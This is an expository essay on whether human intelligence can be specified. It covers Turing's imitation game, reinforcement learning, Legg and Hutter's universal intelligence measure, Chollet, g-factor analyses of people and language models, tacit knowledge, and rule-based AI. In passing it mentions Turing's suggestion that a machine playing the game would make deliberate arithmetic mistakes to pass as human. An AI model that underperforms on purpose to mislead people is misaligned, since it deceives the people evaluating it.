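# Can Human Intelligence Be Specified? Language, Logical Thought and Fine Motor Control as Tests for Machines

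## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

Human intelligence is the set of abilities with which people learn, reason, solve problems, communicate and adapt to their surroundings. People use these abilities with little effort, but nobody has written a complete specification of them. A specification would be a statement of what an ability does, exact enough to build a machine that has it or to test whether a machine has it. Without one, anyone who wants to do either needs a substitute. One proposed substitute is an account of how people acquire these abilities, through repeated trial and error aided by memory.

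### Descartes's two tests and Turing's game

The problem of telling a person from a clever machine is older than the computer. In *Discourse on the method* (1637), Descartes imagined machines that were shaped like human bodies and imitated human actions as closely as practice allows, and he proposed two tests that would still expose them. The first test is language. Descartes thought a machine might utter words, and even words that fit what someone does to it. It might ask what you want when touched in one place and cry out in pain when touched in another. But it could never rearrange its words to reply sensibly to whatever people say in its presence. The second test is action. A machine might do many things as well as people do or better, but it would fail at others, which would show that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge.

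Both of Descartes's tests concern the range of what a machine can do, rather than how well it does any one thing. His language test required only what people of the least intellect can do, and he gave no credit for superhuman performance at a single task, noting that a clock measures time more exactly than any person. His argument for the action test assumes that a machine needs a special arrangement of parts for each action. Reason, he argued, serves on every occasion, but no machine could hold enough arrangements to cover all the occurrences of life. He called this "morally impossible", which then meant impossible for all practical purposes but fell short of a proof.

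Three centuries later, the mathematician Alan Turing undercut the premise in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He explained that a digital computer is universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed and a suitable program, it can mimic any machine that jumps between distinct states. New behaviour then needs a new program but no new parts. Descartes's tests can still be used, but his reason for expecting every machine to fail them no longer holds.

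Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. In the original version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. He also predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of answering correctly after five minutes. Readers often mistake this forecast for the pass mark.

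The game lets the interrogator raise almost any subject, but it rewards resembling a person over giving good answers. In one of Turing's specimen exchanges, the witness is asked to add 34957 and 70764, pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing may or may not have planted the error, but he says elsewhere in the paper that a machine playing well would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would reveal that it was a machine. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on machines and games, Plaat (2020) mainly objects that some human behaviour is unintelligent, some intelligent behaviour is unlike anything a human does, and the game discourages the second kind. Plaat's example of how little it may take to pass as human is Eliza, a 1966 program that used keywords to turn users' own words back on them and convinced some people that they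 were talking to a person.

### Why language, logical thought and fine motor control

Turing saw it as an advantage that his game sharply separates physical from intellectual capacities. The interrogator cannot see or touch the witnesses, or demand practical demonstrations. The game therefore omits much of Descartes's action test, since a machine need only talk convincingly about tying a knot. Testing fine motor control, the precise use of the hands, alongside language and logical thought restores what the game leaves out. The three abilities are also useful together because people have stated the rules of some more fully than others.

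Language depends on norms, which are standards of correct use that speakers follow but seldom state. Turing gave a good example, though he did not label it as one. An interrogator asks a witness why Shakespeare's "summer's day" could not be "a winter's day", since that would also scan. The witness answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The interrogator objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and the witness replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Any fluent speaker understands this at once, but no grammar book contains the rule.

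In logical thought, by contrast, a logician can write down exactly which steps are permitted. These rules specify what makes reasoning correct, but not how a person finds a proof worth having. They permit a great many steps at each point, and Turing remarked that the choice among them separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one, not a sound reasoner from a fallacious one.

Manual skill has hardly any stated rules. In the *Introduction* to their textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto describe a man making breakfast. He opens a cupboard, picks a cereal box, reaches for it, grasps it, and pours the milk, watching that the bowl does not overflow. Along the way he decides whether to carry things over in one trip or two. Each step depends on eye movements and quick judgements that he could not list afterwards. Psychologists have found some similarity between this sort of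 skill and language. In *Structure and function of declarative and nondeclarative memory systems*, Squire and Zola (1996) group the learning of movement skills with the learning of artificial grammars (letter strings that follow hidden rules) as forms of nonconscious learning.

A lack of stated rules does not prove that no rules exist. Turing agreed that nobody can write rules of conduct for every eventuality, such as a traffic light that shows red and green together. But he distinguished these rules, which a person can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which describe what a person's body does whether or not the person knows them. Failing to find such laws, he argued, would not show that there are none. As an example, he described a small program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone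 to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. The program had a short, exact specification, but an observer who saw only its behaviour had little hope of working it out.

### Listing, measuring and naming the process

People who set out to characterise intelligence may be doing any of three jobs, and arguments go astray when one job passes for another.

Plaat reports that most definitions of intelligence in psychology mention recognition, reasoning, memory, learning, problem solving and adaptation to one's environment. Such a list gives a builder goals, but it doesn't specify how to reach them or how much of each ability is enough.

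Measurement assigns a score or a verdict. Turing's game is one measure, and the Elo rating in chess is another. Elo ratings are calculated from the results of games between pairs of players, with a beginner at around 800 and a professional at around 2400. The rating works without a theory of chess skill because the rules of chess define what counts as winning. Plaat contrasts this with preparing a meal, performing a dance or falling in love, where goals and rules are mostly implicit.

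The remaining job is to name the process that produces the ability. Researchers in artificial intelligence have tended to neglect this, since on Plaat's account they care more about behaviour than about the method behind it. Turing wanted his game to admit a machine that works even though its engineers cannot describe how it operates, because they built it largely by experiment. If such a machine passed the measure, nobody would yet have named the process. Someone could also name the right process for learning a language and still have no agreed way to score how well anyone speaks it.

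The claim that intelligence is trial and error with memory is about a process. A machine's good test scores support this claim only if the machine learned by trial and error with memory. We cannot refute the claim by defining intelligence as a list of abilities.

### Reinforcement learning from the beginning

Reinforcement learning is the formal version of trial-and-error learning. A learner (textbooks say "agent") faces a situation, takes an action, and receives a number measuring how good the result was. Nobody tells it which action was correct, whereas in supervised learning a teacher supplies examples with the right answers attached.

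The *state* is the information the learner has about its surroundings at a given moment, and an *action* is what it does next. The *reward* is the number it receives in return, and its only aim is to maximize the total over the long run. A *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. An *episode* is one complete attempt, such as a play of a game or a trip through a maze, to use the examples in Sutton and Barto's lecture slides. The method also covers tasks that never break into episodes. The *value* of a state is the total reward the learner can expect from that state onward. Value matters because reward is often delayed, so a state that brings nothing now may still be worth reaching if good states usually follow it.

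Sutton and Barto explain the mechanism with tic-tac-toe. The learner plays X against an imperfect opponent and keeps a table with one number for every possible position, its current estimate of the chance of winning from there. Positions with three Xs in a row get 1. Lost and drawn positions get 0, and everything else starts at 0.5. On most turns the learner picks the move that leads to the highest number in the table. Now and then it picks another at random, because otherwise it would never discover moves that it has underrated. After each ordinary move it shifts the earlier position's number a fraction of the way toward the later one's:

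new V(earlier) = V(earlier) + α × [V(later) − V(earlier)]

Here V is the value and α, the step size, is a small fraction that sets the speed of learning.

Suppose that α is 0.2 and that in three consecutive games the learner reaches position A after its second move and position B after its third. It wins the first two games and loses the last.

| | Result | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
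| Before play | | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| After game 1 | Win | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| After game 2 | Win | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| After game 3 | Loss | 0.552 | 0.544 |

In game 1, the step from A to B leaves A unchanged because both values are 0.5. The win then raises B to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. In game 2, A moves toward B's new value, reaching 0.5 + 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.52, and the win raises B to 0.6 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.68. In game 3, A rises to 0.52 + 0.2 × (0.68 − 0.52) = 0.552, and the loss then lowers B to 0.68 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.68) = 0.544.

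The value of A went up during the third game, even though the learner lost. The effect of a result moves back one position per game, so the first two wins were still reaching A during that game, and the loss would start to reach it in a fourth. The method handles delayed reward this way, which is why it needs so many episodes. If the step size shrinks in the right way over time, the table converges on the true chances of winning against any fixed opponent, and the learner's ordinary moves become the best ones available. The learner ends up setting traps several moves deep without any model of how the opponent thinks.

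The table doesn't work for larger problems. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and a player can visit only a tiny fraction of them. In the 1990s, Gerry Tesauro's program combined the same update with an artificial neural network, which let it apply what it had learned to positions it had never seen. It eventually played better than the best humans.

Before learning began in either game, though, people had specified what a position is, which moves are legal and what counts as winning. Sutton and Barto say that their book mostly leaves aside how a learner gets its description of the state. In their slides, they ask whether a single reward number can express a goal and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible". In a conversation, it is far from obvious what the state is or who assigns the reward.

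### What memory could add

The table in the example is a limited form of memory. After game 3 it holds 0.544 for position B, but no record that the learner won twice and then lost. People remember much more, and in several forms. *Conscious and Unconscious Memory Systems* (2015) separates working memory from long-term memory, and divides long-term memory into a declarative part, which is open to conscious recall, and a nondeclarative part, which includes habits and skills. Different brain systems support these kinds of memory. The amnesic patient H.M. had impaired declarative memory, but he could hold a number in mind for a short time as well as other people his age could, and he kept his remote childhood memories.

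Working memory is the small amount of information that a person holds and manipulates for seconds while using it. Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch described it in the 1970s as a limited-capacity system that serves understanding, learning and reasoning, according to *The Neuroanatomical, Neurophysiological and Psychological Basis of Memory*. It could give a trial-and-error learner a better state. A listener who has forgotten the start of a sentence cannot choose a good reply, however well practiced the policy is, and someone working through a proof has to keep the premises in mind.

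Episodic memory holds particular past events, such as one lost game, and would help a player learn faster. Declarative learning can happen in a single trial, according to *Behavioral Signatures of Memory Resources for Language*, although recall is slow and fallible. A player who remembers how game 3 went wrong can avoid that line of play in game 4, when the value table has barely changed.

Semantic memory is general knowledge of facts and meanings, without the memory of when or where it was learned. Some of it comes from memories of events, which gradually lose their time and place, as *Representationalism can connect neuroscience and philosophy* describes. Semantic memory lets a learner apply one lesson to many tasks. It also stores what other people say, so a person can know that a stove is hot without touching it.

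Procedural memory is memory for how to do things, and *Memory and Self* gives riding a bike, driving a car and playing the piano as examples. It builds up slowly and shows only in changed behaviour. Of the four kinds of memory, it is the closest to what reinforcement learning already produces, a policy that improves with practice but that the system cannot put into words. Procedural memory could add a store where well-practised movements run automatically, leaving working memory free.

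### The thesis in its weak and strong forms

The weak form of the thesis is that trial and error contributes to human intelligence, and that people talk, reason and handle objects as well as they do partly because they have learned from their own results. The strong form is that trial and error with memory is sufficient, so a learner with enough episodes and the right kinds of memory would acquire all three abilities with nothing else. Some researchers defend a claim close to the strong form under the slogan "reward is enough".

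Turing held the weak form and rejected the strong one. He estimated that sixty programmers, each writing a thousand digits of program a day for fifty years, might just manage to program the adult mind directly, but he wanted a quicker way. He suggested programming something like a child's mind and educating it. He had already taught one such machine a few things using signals for reward and punishment, though he thought the method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. But rewards and punishments, he wrote, "can at best be a part of the teaching process", because a pupil who learns only from yes-or-no signals gets at most one binary digit of information from each. Twenty signals can pick out one possibility among 2²⁰, or about a million, which is far too few to identify the text of a poem. Turing's example was a child who has to discover the words of "Casabianca" this way,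 with a blow for every wrong guess. Language avoids this limit by giving the teacher another way to convey information.

That argument shows that the strong form is loosely worded. Semantic memory stores what teachers say, and if "memory" covers anything a learner has ever heard or read, "trial and error with memory" includes instruction and becomes hard to refute. The strong form makes a definite claim only if "memory" means memory of what the learner's own attempts produced. Abilities present at birth raise a similar question. A gazelle calf struggles to its feet within minutes and runs at 20 miles per hour half an hour later, which leaves little time for trial and error. Sutton and Barto use the calf as an example of learning by interaction, and say in the same chapter that reinforcement learning does not require a blank slate, since evolution or a designer can supply knowledge in advance.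 Defenders of the weak form can accept all of this, but defenders of the strong form have to say how much built-in knowledge they allow before they credit evolution instead of learning.

Evidence that people acquire an ability equally well without feedback on their attempts would count against the weak form for that ability. The strong form would be false if even one of the three abilities needed instruction, imitation or inborn structure to develop.

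## Definitions, test scores and rules: attempts to say what intelligence is

People have tried to specify intelligence directly by defining it, by building tests and looking for patterns in the scores, and by writing down the rules that a competent person follows.

### Seventy definitions and a formula

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test, thought the fundamental faculty was judgement, or good sense. The psychologist Walter Dearborn defined intelligence as the capacity to learn or profit by experience, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky defined it as the ability to solve hard problems. Robert Sternberg, another psychologist, thought intelligence included skill at achieving whatever a person wants in life, and gave the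 example of becoming a very good basketball player. Most of the other definitions don't mention physical skill. Trial and error appears only in a definition by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who thought intelligence included the capacity to hold back an instinctive response and redesign it through imagined trial and error.

No observation could show which of these definitions is correct. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, borrows a way of judging them from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap held that an exact replacement for a loose everyday concept can be more or less satisfactory, but not true or false. It should stay close to ordinary usage, be exact, help formulate general laws, and be simple. Everyday speech once counted whales as fish, for example, and zoologists gave up that usage because the narrower concept was more useful to them. Chen examines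 six current definitions of intelligence, reports that none has won wide agreement, and proposes another.

Legg and Hutter, who are computer scientists, were more hopeful. Many of the definitions describe an individual that interacts with an environment, succeeds or fails at some goal there, and adapts when the goals or the environment change. They combined these features into a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, had already given this a mathematical form:

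Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols mean the following:

- π (pi) is the agent. It is a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and gives the next action, which makes it a policy in the sense of reinforcement learning.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game or a maze, that answers each action with an observation and a reward.
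- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe, provided that the total reward on offer never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. Most long random strings have no description much shorter than themselves.
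- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, which lies between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter defined V as an expected reward because they wanted to credit good decisions rather than lucky ones. They imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Anyone who answers "yes" gets the note, so after twelve rounds an intelligent player will say "yes" again. The player doesn't know that a "yes" in round thirteen will get them shot. Someone who never noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive, but that wouldn't make them more intelligent.

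The environments need weights because E is infinite, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, if an intelligence test includes the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next value is 58. That answer counts as wrong because the rule behind it is more complicated.

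A simple example with two environments shows how much the weights matter. One environment is a game in which one of two buttons gives a reward and the agent has to find out which. The other is chess. Suppose the button game takes 2 bits to describe and chess takes 5, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. One agent is a chess program that presses buttons more or less at random, and the other is a simple learner that plays chess very badly.

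| Agent | Reward in button game | Reward in chess | Plain total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.081 |
| Simple learner | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.228 |

The simple learner has the higher weighted total, although the chess program has the higher plain total. With realistic figures, chess might take 500 more bits to describe than the button game, and it would then count for 1/2⁵⁰⁰ as much. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence and rate Deep Blue, the IBM computer built to play chess, as having very low intelligence. Descartes would have agreed, since he did not treat a clock's ability to keep better time than a person as a sign of intelligence.

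No one can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, call this the main drawback of the definition. The definition can still serve as a standard to approximate, if it is the right one.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter must therefore choose a *reference machine*, an idealised general-purpose computer on which to measure K. In the toy case, suppose we choose a machine with chess built in, so that chess takes 2 bits to describe and the button game takes 5. The chess program then scores 0.256 and the simple learner 0.053, which reverses the ranking again.

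Legg and Hutter noted in 2006 that changing the reference machine could alter rankings, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter prove that for any policy a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, some reference machine gives that policy a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

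The proof uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a chosen policy. Once the agent deviates, it never gets any reward again. If the reference machine makes this environment very simple to describe, the environment gets nearly all the weight, and following the policy becomes almost the best thing any agent can do.

The same trick works against AIXI, a theoretical learner devised by Hutter that plans by considering all environments and giving simpler ones more weight. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it and the measure use the same reference machine. But with a badly chosen machine, AIXI starts out convinced that leaving some arbitrary policy leads to permanent punishment. It then follows that policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so, and never learns whether the punishment is real. Its score can fall almost to the minimum.

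A system that only makes predictions doesn't have this problem. It sees what came next after each guess, so a poor choice of machine causes only a limited number of extra errors. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. This matters for the claim that intelligence is trial and error with memory, because trial and error cannot correct a belief that stops the learner from making the trial. Leike and Hutter report that extra exploration helps, but it requires the learner to try things it has good reason to think are harmful or dangerous.

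A defender of the measure can reply that the machines in these proofs are contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory test of which machines are natural. One proposal was to require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short program, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

### Efficiency at acquiring skills

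François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 against judging intelligence by skill. When a person plays chess well, we can infer some general ability to learn, because nobody is born knowing chess. We cannot infer the same about a program, because its makers may have built the skill in or trained it with almost unlimited practice.

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a stated range of tasks. The calculation has to allow for the system's *priors*, meaning what it knew at the start, and for its experience, meaning how much practice it had. It also allows for generalisation difficulty, which depends on how far the test situations differ from those met in practice. Chollet measures this difficulty as a fraction:

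generalisation difficulty = H(test solution, given practice solution) / H(test solution)

H is again the length of a shortest program. Suppose the shortest program good enough for the test is 200 bits long. Someone who already has the shortest perfect program for the practice situations needs 50 more bits to produce the 200-bit program. The difficulty is then 50/200, or 0.25. If the practice program already passes the test, the difficulty is zero, and passing shows little about the system's intelligence.

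Chollet's definition fills a gap in the trial-and-error account, which doesn't limit the number of trials. A program that needs 10,000 games of tic-tac-toe and a child who plays as well after twenty have both learned from their results, but on Chollet's definition they may differ greatly in intelligence. How much they differ depends on what the child knew before the first game. Chollet's best guess is that humans start with a small set of inborn expectations about solid objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry, though he concedes that psychologists have not settled the exact list.

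Chollet rejected Legg and Hutter's ambition to rank all possible agents on one scale. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, no method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem, so every learner is specialised to some degree. People, for example, are good at finding a short route through a handful of points but much worse at finding the longest, presumably because they evolved to navigate. Chollet proposed to measure machines on tasks that matter to humans, and his formalism gives each task a value that he openly calls subjective. Legg and Hutter's measure also requires a subjective choice, but it is hidden in the reference machine.

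Like Turing's game, both definitions leave open how the learner came by its ability.

### What test scores have in common

Psychologists began to measure intelligence without an agreed definition. Francis Galton's early tests covered reaction times, hearing and physical coordination. Binet thought more complex mental tasks would be more revealing, and in his 1905 test children named parts of the body, counted coins and remembered digits, among other tasks. Legg and Hutter report that the results predicted how well children did at school. Later tests followed Binet more than Galton, so dexterity has been only a small part of them.

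In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. He proposed that a single underlying factor, called *g* for general intelligence, contributes to all of them. Factor analysis extracts such a factor from the correlations between test scores. A correlation of 1 means that scores on two tests rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. For example, vocabulary and arithmetic scores might have a correlation of 0.56, vocabulary and puzzles 0.48, and arithmetic and puzzles 0.42.

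If *g* is all that links the tests, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their *loadings*, where a test's loading is its correlation with *g*. The square of vocabulary's loading is then 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for puzzles. Three tests are a weak check on the theory, because three correlations are just enough to determine three loadings. Four tests have six correlations but only four loadings, so a single factor may fail to fit.

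Researchers also use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between people. With four unrelated tests, the best such sum captures 25 per cent. If every pair has a correlation of 0.4, it captures 55 per cent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives the usual figure for human tests as between 40 and 60 per cent.

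In 1993 the psychologist John Carroll drew on hundreds of earlier analyses to arrange abilities in three layers, with *g* at the top, several broad abilities in the middle and many narrow skills at the bottom. Psychologists merged his scheme with the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn to form the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Cattell had separated *fluid* reasoning, which solves unfamiliar problems, from *crystallised* knowledge, which people gain through learning. The broad abilities also include working memory, processing speed, visual and auditory processing, and retrieval from long-term memory. Longer versions of the list add manual dexterity, though the standard tests seldom measure it. The list is psychology's most detailed specification of intelligence, and some recent definitions of artificial general intelligence use it as a checklist.

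The psychologist Edwin Boring remarked in 1923 that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. By that definition alone, different sets of tests would measure different intelligences. In practice, they yield nearly the same *g*, with correlations above 0.95 between them, and *g* predicts school results and job performance, so the tests evidently measure something real. But test designers have broadly similar ideas about what belongs in a test, and anything they all leave out will also be missing from *g*.

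A more serious limit is that *g* describes differences between people. Almost every adult can hold a conversation and pick up a cup. If everyone passes a test, its scores don't vary and so can't correlate with anything. Factor analysis therefore reveals little about the abilities people share, which are the ones machine builders have found hardest to specify.

### Why the scores correlate

Spearman thought that *g* was a kind of mental energy. Others have suggested that it is the speed of the brain or a particular network within it. Krakauer separates these claims about a cause from the statistical pattern itself, because several explanations account for the pattern without a single cause.

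In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed an explanation of why test scores correlate that doesn't require a general ability. If the mind contains 100 independent small elements and each test draws on 50 of them at random, any two tests will share about 25 elements, which gives them a correlation of about 0.5. All the correlations are positive and a general factor emerges, but nothing in the mind corresponds to it. In process overlap theory, a more recent, related theory, tests correlate because they use some of the same mental processes. In the mutualism theory, abilities start out separate but correlate by adulthood because growth in one helps others grow. For example, a child with a better memory learns more words, which makes it easier to follow explanations.

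The correlations alone cannot show which of these theories is right. Mutualism fits most easily with an account based on learning, since it treats the general factor as a result of development. If Spearman was right, people differ in something that was there before they learned anything, and trial and error would be at best part of the explanation.

### A general factor in AI models

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, applied the same statistics to machines. He treated 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025 as the people and 14 benchmarks, or standard sets of scored problems, as the tests. Only 42 per cent of the table had entries, because old models were never tested on the new benchmarks and new models often aren't tested on the old ones. The 28 pairs of benchmarks with enough data to compare were all positively correlated, with a mean correlation of 0.82.

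Nineteen models had scores on all five core benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One component captured 90 per cent of the variation in these scores, well above the usual human figure. This is partly because later models are better at everything. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure fell to 77 per cent.

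He also looked at models released close together. The component captured 92 per cent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77 per cent among those from April to September 2024. Krakauer thinks this is because companies at first all trained larger models on more data, and then began to specialise. But each figure is based on seven models, so much of the fall could be due to which models were included. An even lower figure of 64 per cent, for the period after September 2024, comes from only four models and a different set of four benchmarks. Krakauer suspects that a second factor appeared then, but his significance tests do not confirm one in any of the samples large enough to test.

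Krakauer also argues that models trade one ability against another. After he subtracted the general component, most of the remaining correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24. This is weak evidence for a trade-off, because when five tests load almost equally on a component, as these did, subtracting it forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25. The pattern of pairings is more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming.

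A general factor among models doesn't show that they have general intelligence in the everyday sense. Models train on overlapping text, and companies tune them to do well on known benchmarks, either of which could make scores rise together. An earlier analysis of 591 models found a general factor that explained about 66 per cent of the variation, and its authors preferred to call what it measured achievement. None of the five core benchmarks requires the use of a hand. Each one also becomes useless for this kind of analysis once all the leading models pass it.

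### Skill that cannot be told

Definitions and test scores describe ability but not the knowledge behind it. The more ambitious project was to write down what a competent person knows, and some philosophers doubted that anyone could finish it.

In 1949 Gilbert Ryle argued against the idea that acting intelligently means consulting a rule and then applying it. People can consult a rule well or badly, and if doing it well required consulting a further rule, nobody could ever begin. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is true. A boy who learned chess by watching others might make only legal moves without being able to state the rules. Some later philosophers replied that knowing how is still knowledge of facts, and that people can use a fact without stopping to consider it. If they are right, Ryle's regress does not arise, but the boy still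 cannot state the rules.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called this sort of knowledge *tacit*, writing that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is the cyclist, who keeps upright by steering into each fall. Polanyi worked out that for a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the turn should be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Most cyclists have never heard of this rule, and learning it wouldn't help them to ride. A physicist can state the rule, but riders don't balance by following it, so the example doesn't show that skill has no rules, as is often claimed.

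Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, published in 1953, raises a problem even for rules that people can state. A teacher trains a pupil to count up in twos. The pupil does it correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Nothing he wrote up to 1000 conflicts with the rule he seems to be using. The teacher could explain what "add 2" means, but the pupil could misunderstand the explanation too. Wittgenstein answered that following a rule is a custom that people learn through training and in which others can correct them.

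Legg and Hutter's example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 raises the same difficulty. They choose the simplest rule that fits, but which rule is simplest depends on the reference machine. Wittgenstein would say that humans continue the sequence in the same way because they are trained alike, and perhaps because they find the same continuations natural to begin with. On either view, the written rule is incomplete without something in the learner that it leaves unstated.

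In 1972 Hubert Dreyfus applied these doubts to AI research. Any rule for everyday life has exceptions, and a rule for handling the exceptions has exceptions too. Dreyfus thought that people avoid this problem because they are already involved in a situation and see what matters in it. He and his brother Stuart later described how skill develops. A beginner at driving follows explicit rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed, while an expert responds to the road. This may accurately describe what expertise feels like, but it is weaker evidence of how expertise works, since an expert might be using rules without being aware of them.

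### Grammars, expert systems and Cyc

To test whether intelligence could be specified, engineers wrote rules and ran them on computers. This was the main approach to AI for several decades, and it worked where the subject had clear boundaries.

Grammar was a natural place to begin, because linguists already had rules for it. But hand-written grammars rejected many sentences that people use and found far too many meanings in others. In the 1960s a program at Harvard analysed the sentence "Time flies like an arrow" and found several readings. One was an instruction to time flies in the way that an arrow would, and in another, insects called "time flies" were fond of an arrow. English grammar permits these readings, and its rules don't explain why speakers never notice them. Adding rules to cover more sentences tended to add more unwanted readings. From the 1990s, programs that learned from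 large collections of text largely replaced hand-written grammars. Many of these programs learned from sentences that linguists had analysed by hand, so linguists' rules still had some influence.

Expert systems applied the same method to professional knowledge. Engineers interviewed specialists and turned the answers into hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. MYCIN, written at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended treatments for blood infections and meningitis. In a blind comparison published in 1979, expert judges rated 65 per cent of its recommendations acceptable, and none of the Stanford specialists in the comparison did better. But MYCIN contained no medical knowledge beyond its rules. The computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out that it would prescribe two weeks of an antibiotic for a patient with cholera, who would die of dehydration before the drug killed the bacteria.

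Rule-based systems were also hard to maintain. The computer manufacturer DEC used a system called XCON to work out which components a customer's order needed. By 1987 XCON had about 6,200 rules, and staff were changing about half of them every year.

Douglas Lenat thought systems like MYCIN failed because they lacked common sense, and in 1984 he set out to supply it. His project, Cyc, employed people to write down what everyone knows, for example that a person who has died stays dead. Lenat expected that once the system had enough of this knowledge, it could learn the rest largely by reading. In 1986 he estimated the job would take about 250,000 rules. Cyc eventually contained tens of millions of facts and rules and had some commercial customers, but it never became the general reasoner Lenat had planned.

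### Does failure to state rules show that there are none?

Turing's small program on the Manchester computer showed that it doesn't, and laboratory work on artificial grammars gives a human example. Volunteers who have studied strings from such a grammar can sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical ones better than chance, but they usually cannot say what the rules are. They may not have learned the experimenter's exact rules, since noticing familiar fragments would also help them sort the strings, but they clearly learned something they could not describe.

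Language models are a larger example of the same point. A trained model is a very long list of numbers with instructions for doing arithmetic on them, and anyone who has the file can run it. It produces fluent sentences of the kind that hand-written grammars could not handle, so there is a complete and exact description of something that writes fluent English. Someone could use this description to build a copy, but not to read off the rules of English or decide whether a given reply is good. It also describes only the model, and a human speaker may work quite differently.

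Asking skilled people what they know and writing down the answers has proved a poor way to reproduce ordinary abilities. In 1958 the physicist Richard Friedberg described a choice between making an activity into a science exact enough to tell a machine precisely what to do and building machines that can do things without being told precisely how. Rule-writers took the first course, and it succeeded for legal moves in chess and for checking the steps of a proof, where people had already fixed the rules.

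The poor results elsewhere are a reason to take learning seriously, but they don't specifically support trial and error. The programs that replaced hand-written grammars learned mostly from examples people had labelled, or by predicting the next word in text people had written. Neither method requires the learner to act and then find out how well the action worked.

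## Mathematical results on whether reward can express every goal

Reinforcement learning scores a learner's results with a single number, the reward. People want many different things, and it isn't obvious that one number can represent them all. Part of this question is mathematical, and researchers have proved some results about it since 2021.

### Two claims about reward

Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the learner receives. "Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes according to their probabilities, so a 50% chance of 10 points counts as 5. The hypothesis is about what a goal is and does not explain how anyone learns to reach one.

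In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) made the bolder proposal that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. The group, which included Sutton, worked at the AI company DeepMind. Their proposal would be trivial if designers could pick a separate reward for each ability, such as a point for every grammatical sentence. They meant that a simple reward would be enough in a sufficiently complicated environment. They imagine an agent that gets one point for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to recognise and handle pebbles, understand the tides, persuade people to help and eventually set up a company.

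They also argued that the most general way to maximise reward is to learn by trial and error, and conjectured that a powerful enough learner in a rich environment would develop general intelligence. They gave no guarantee about how much practice it would need.

They grant that some knowledge must be inborn, since a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion. But a human baby might grow up in the Arctic or in Africa, hunt or farm, or go blind. No brain could hold in advance all the knowledge these lives require, so they argue that people have to learn what their own lives require. This explains why learning is useful, but it applies equally to learning from what other people say, so it doesn't favour trial and error.

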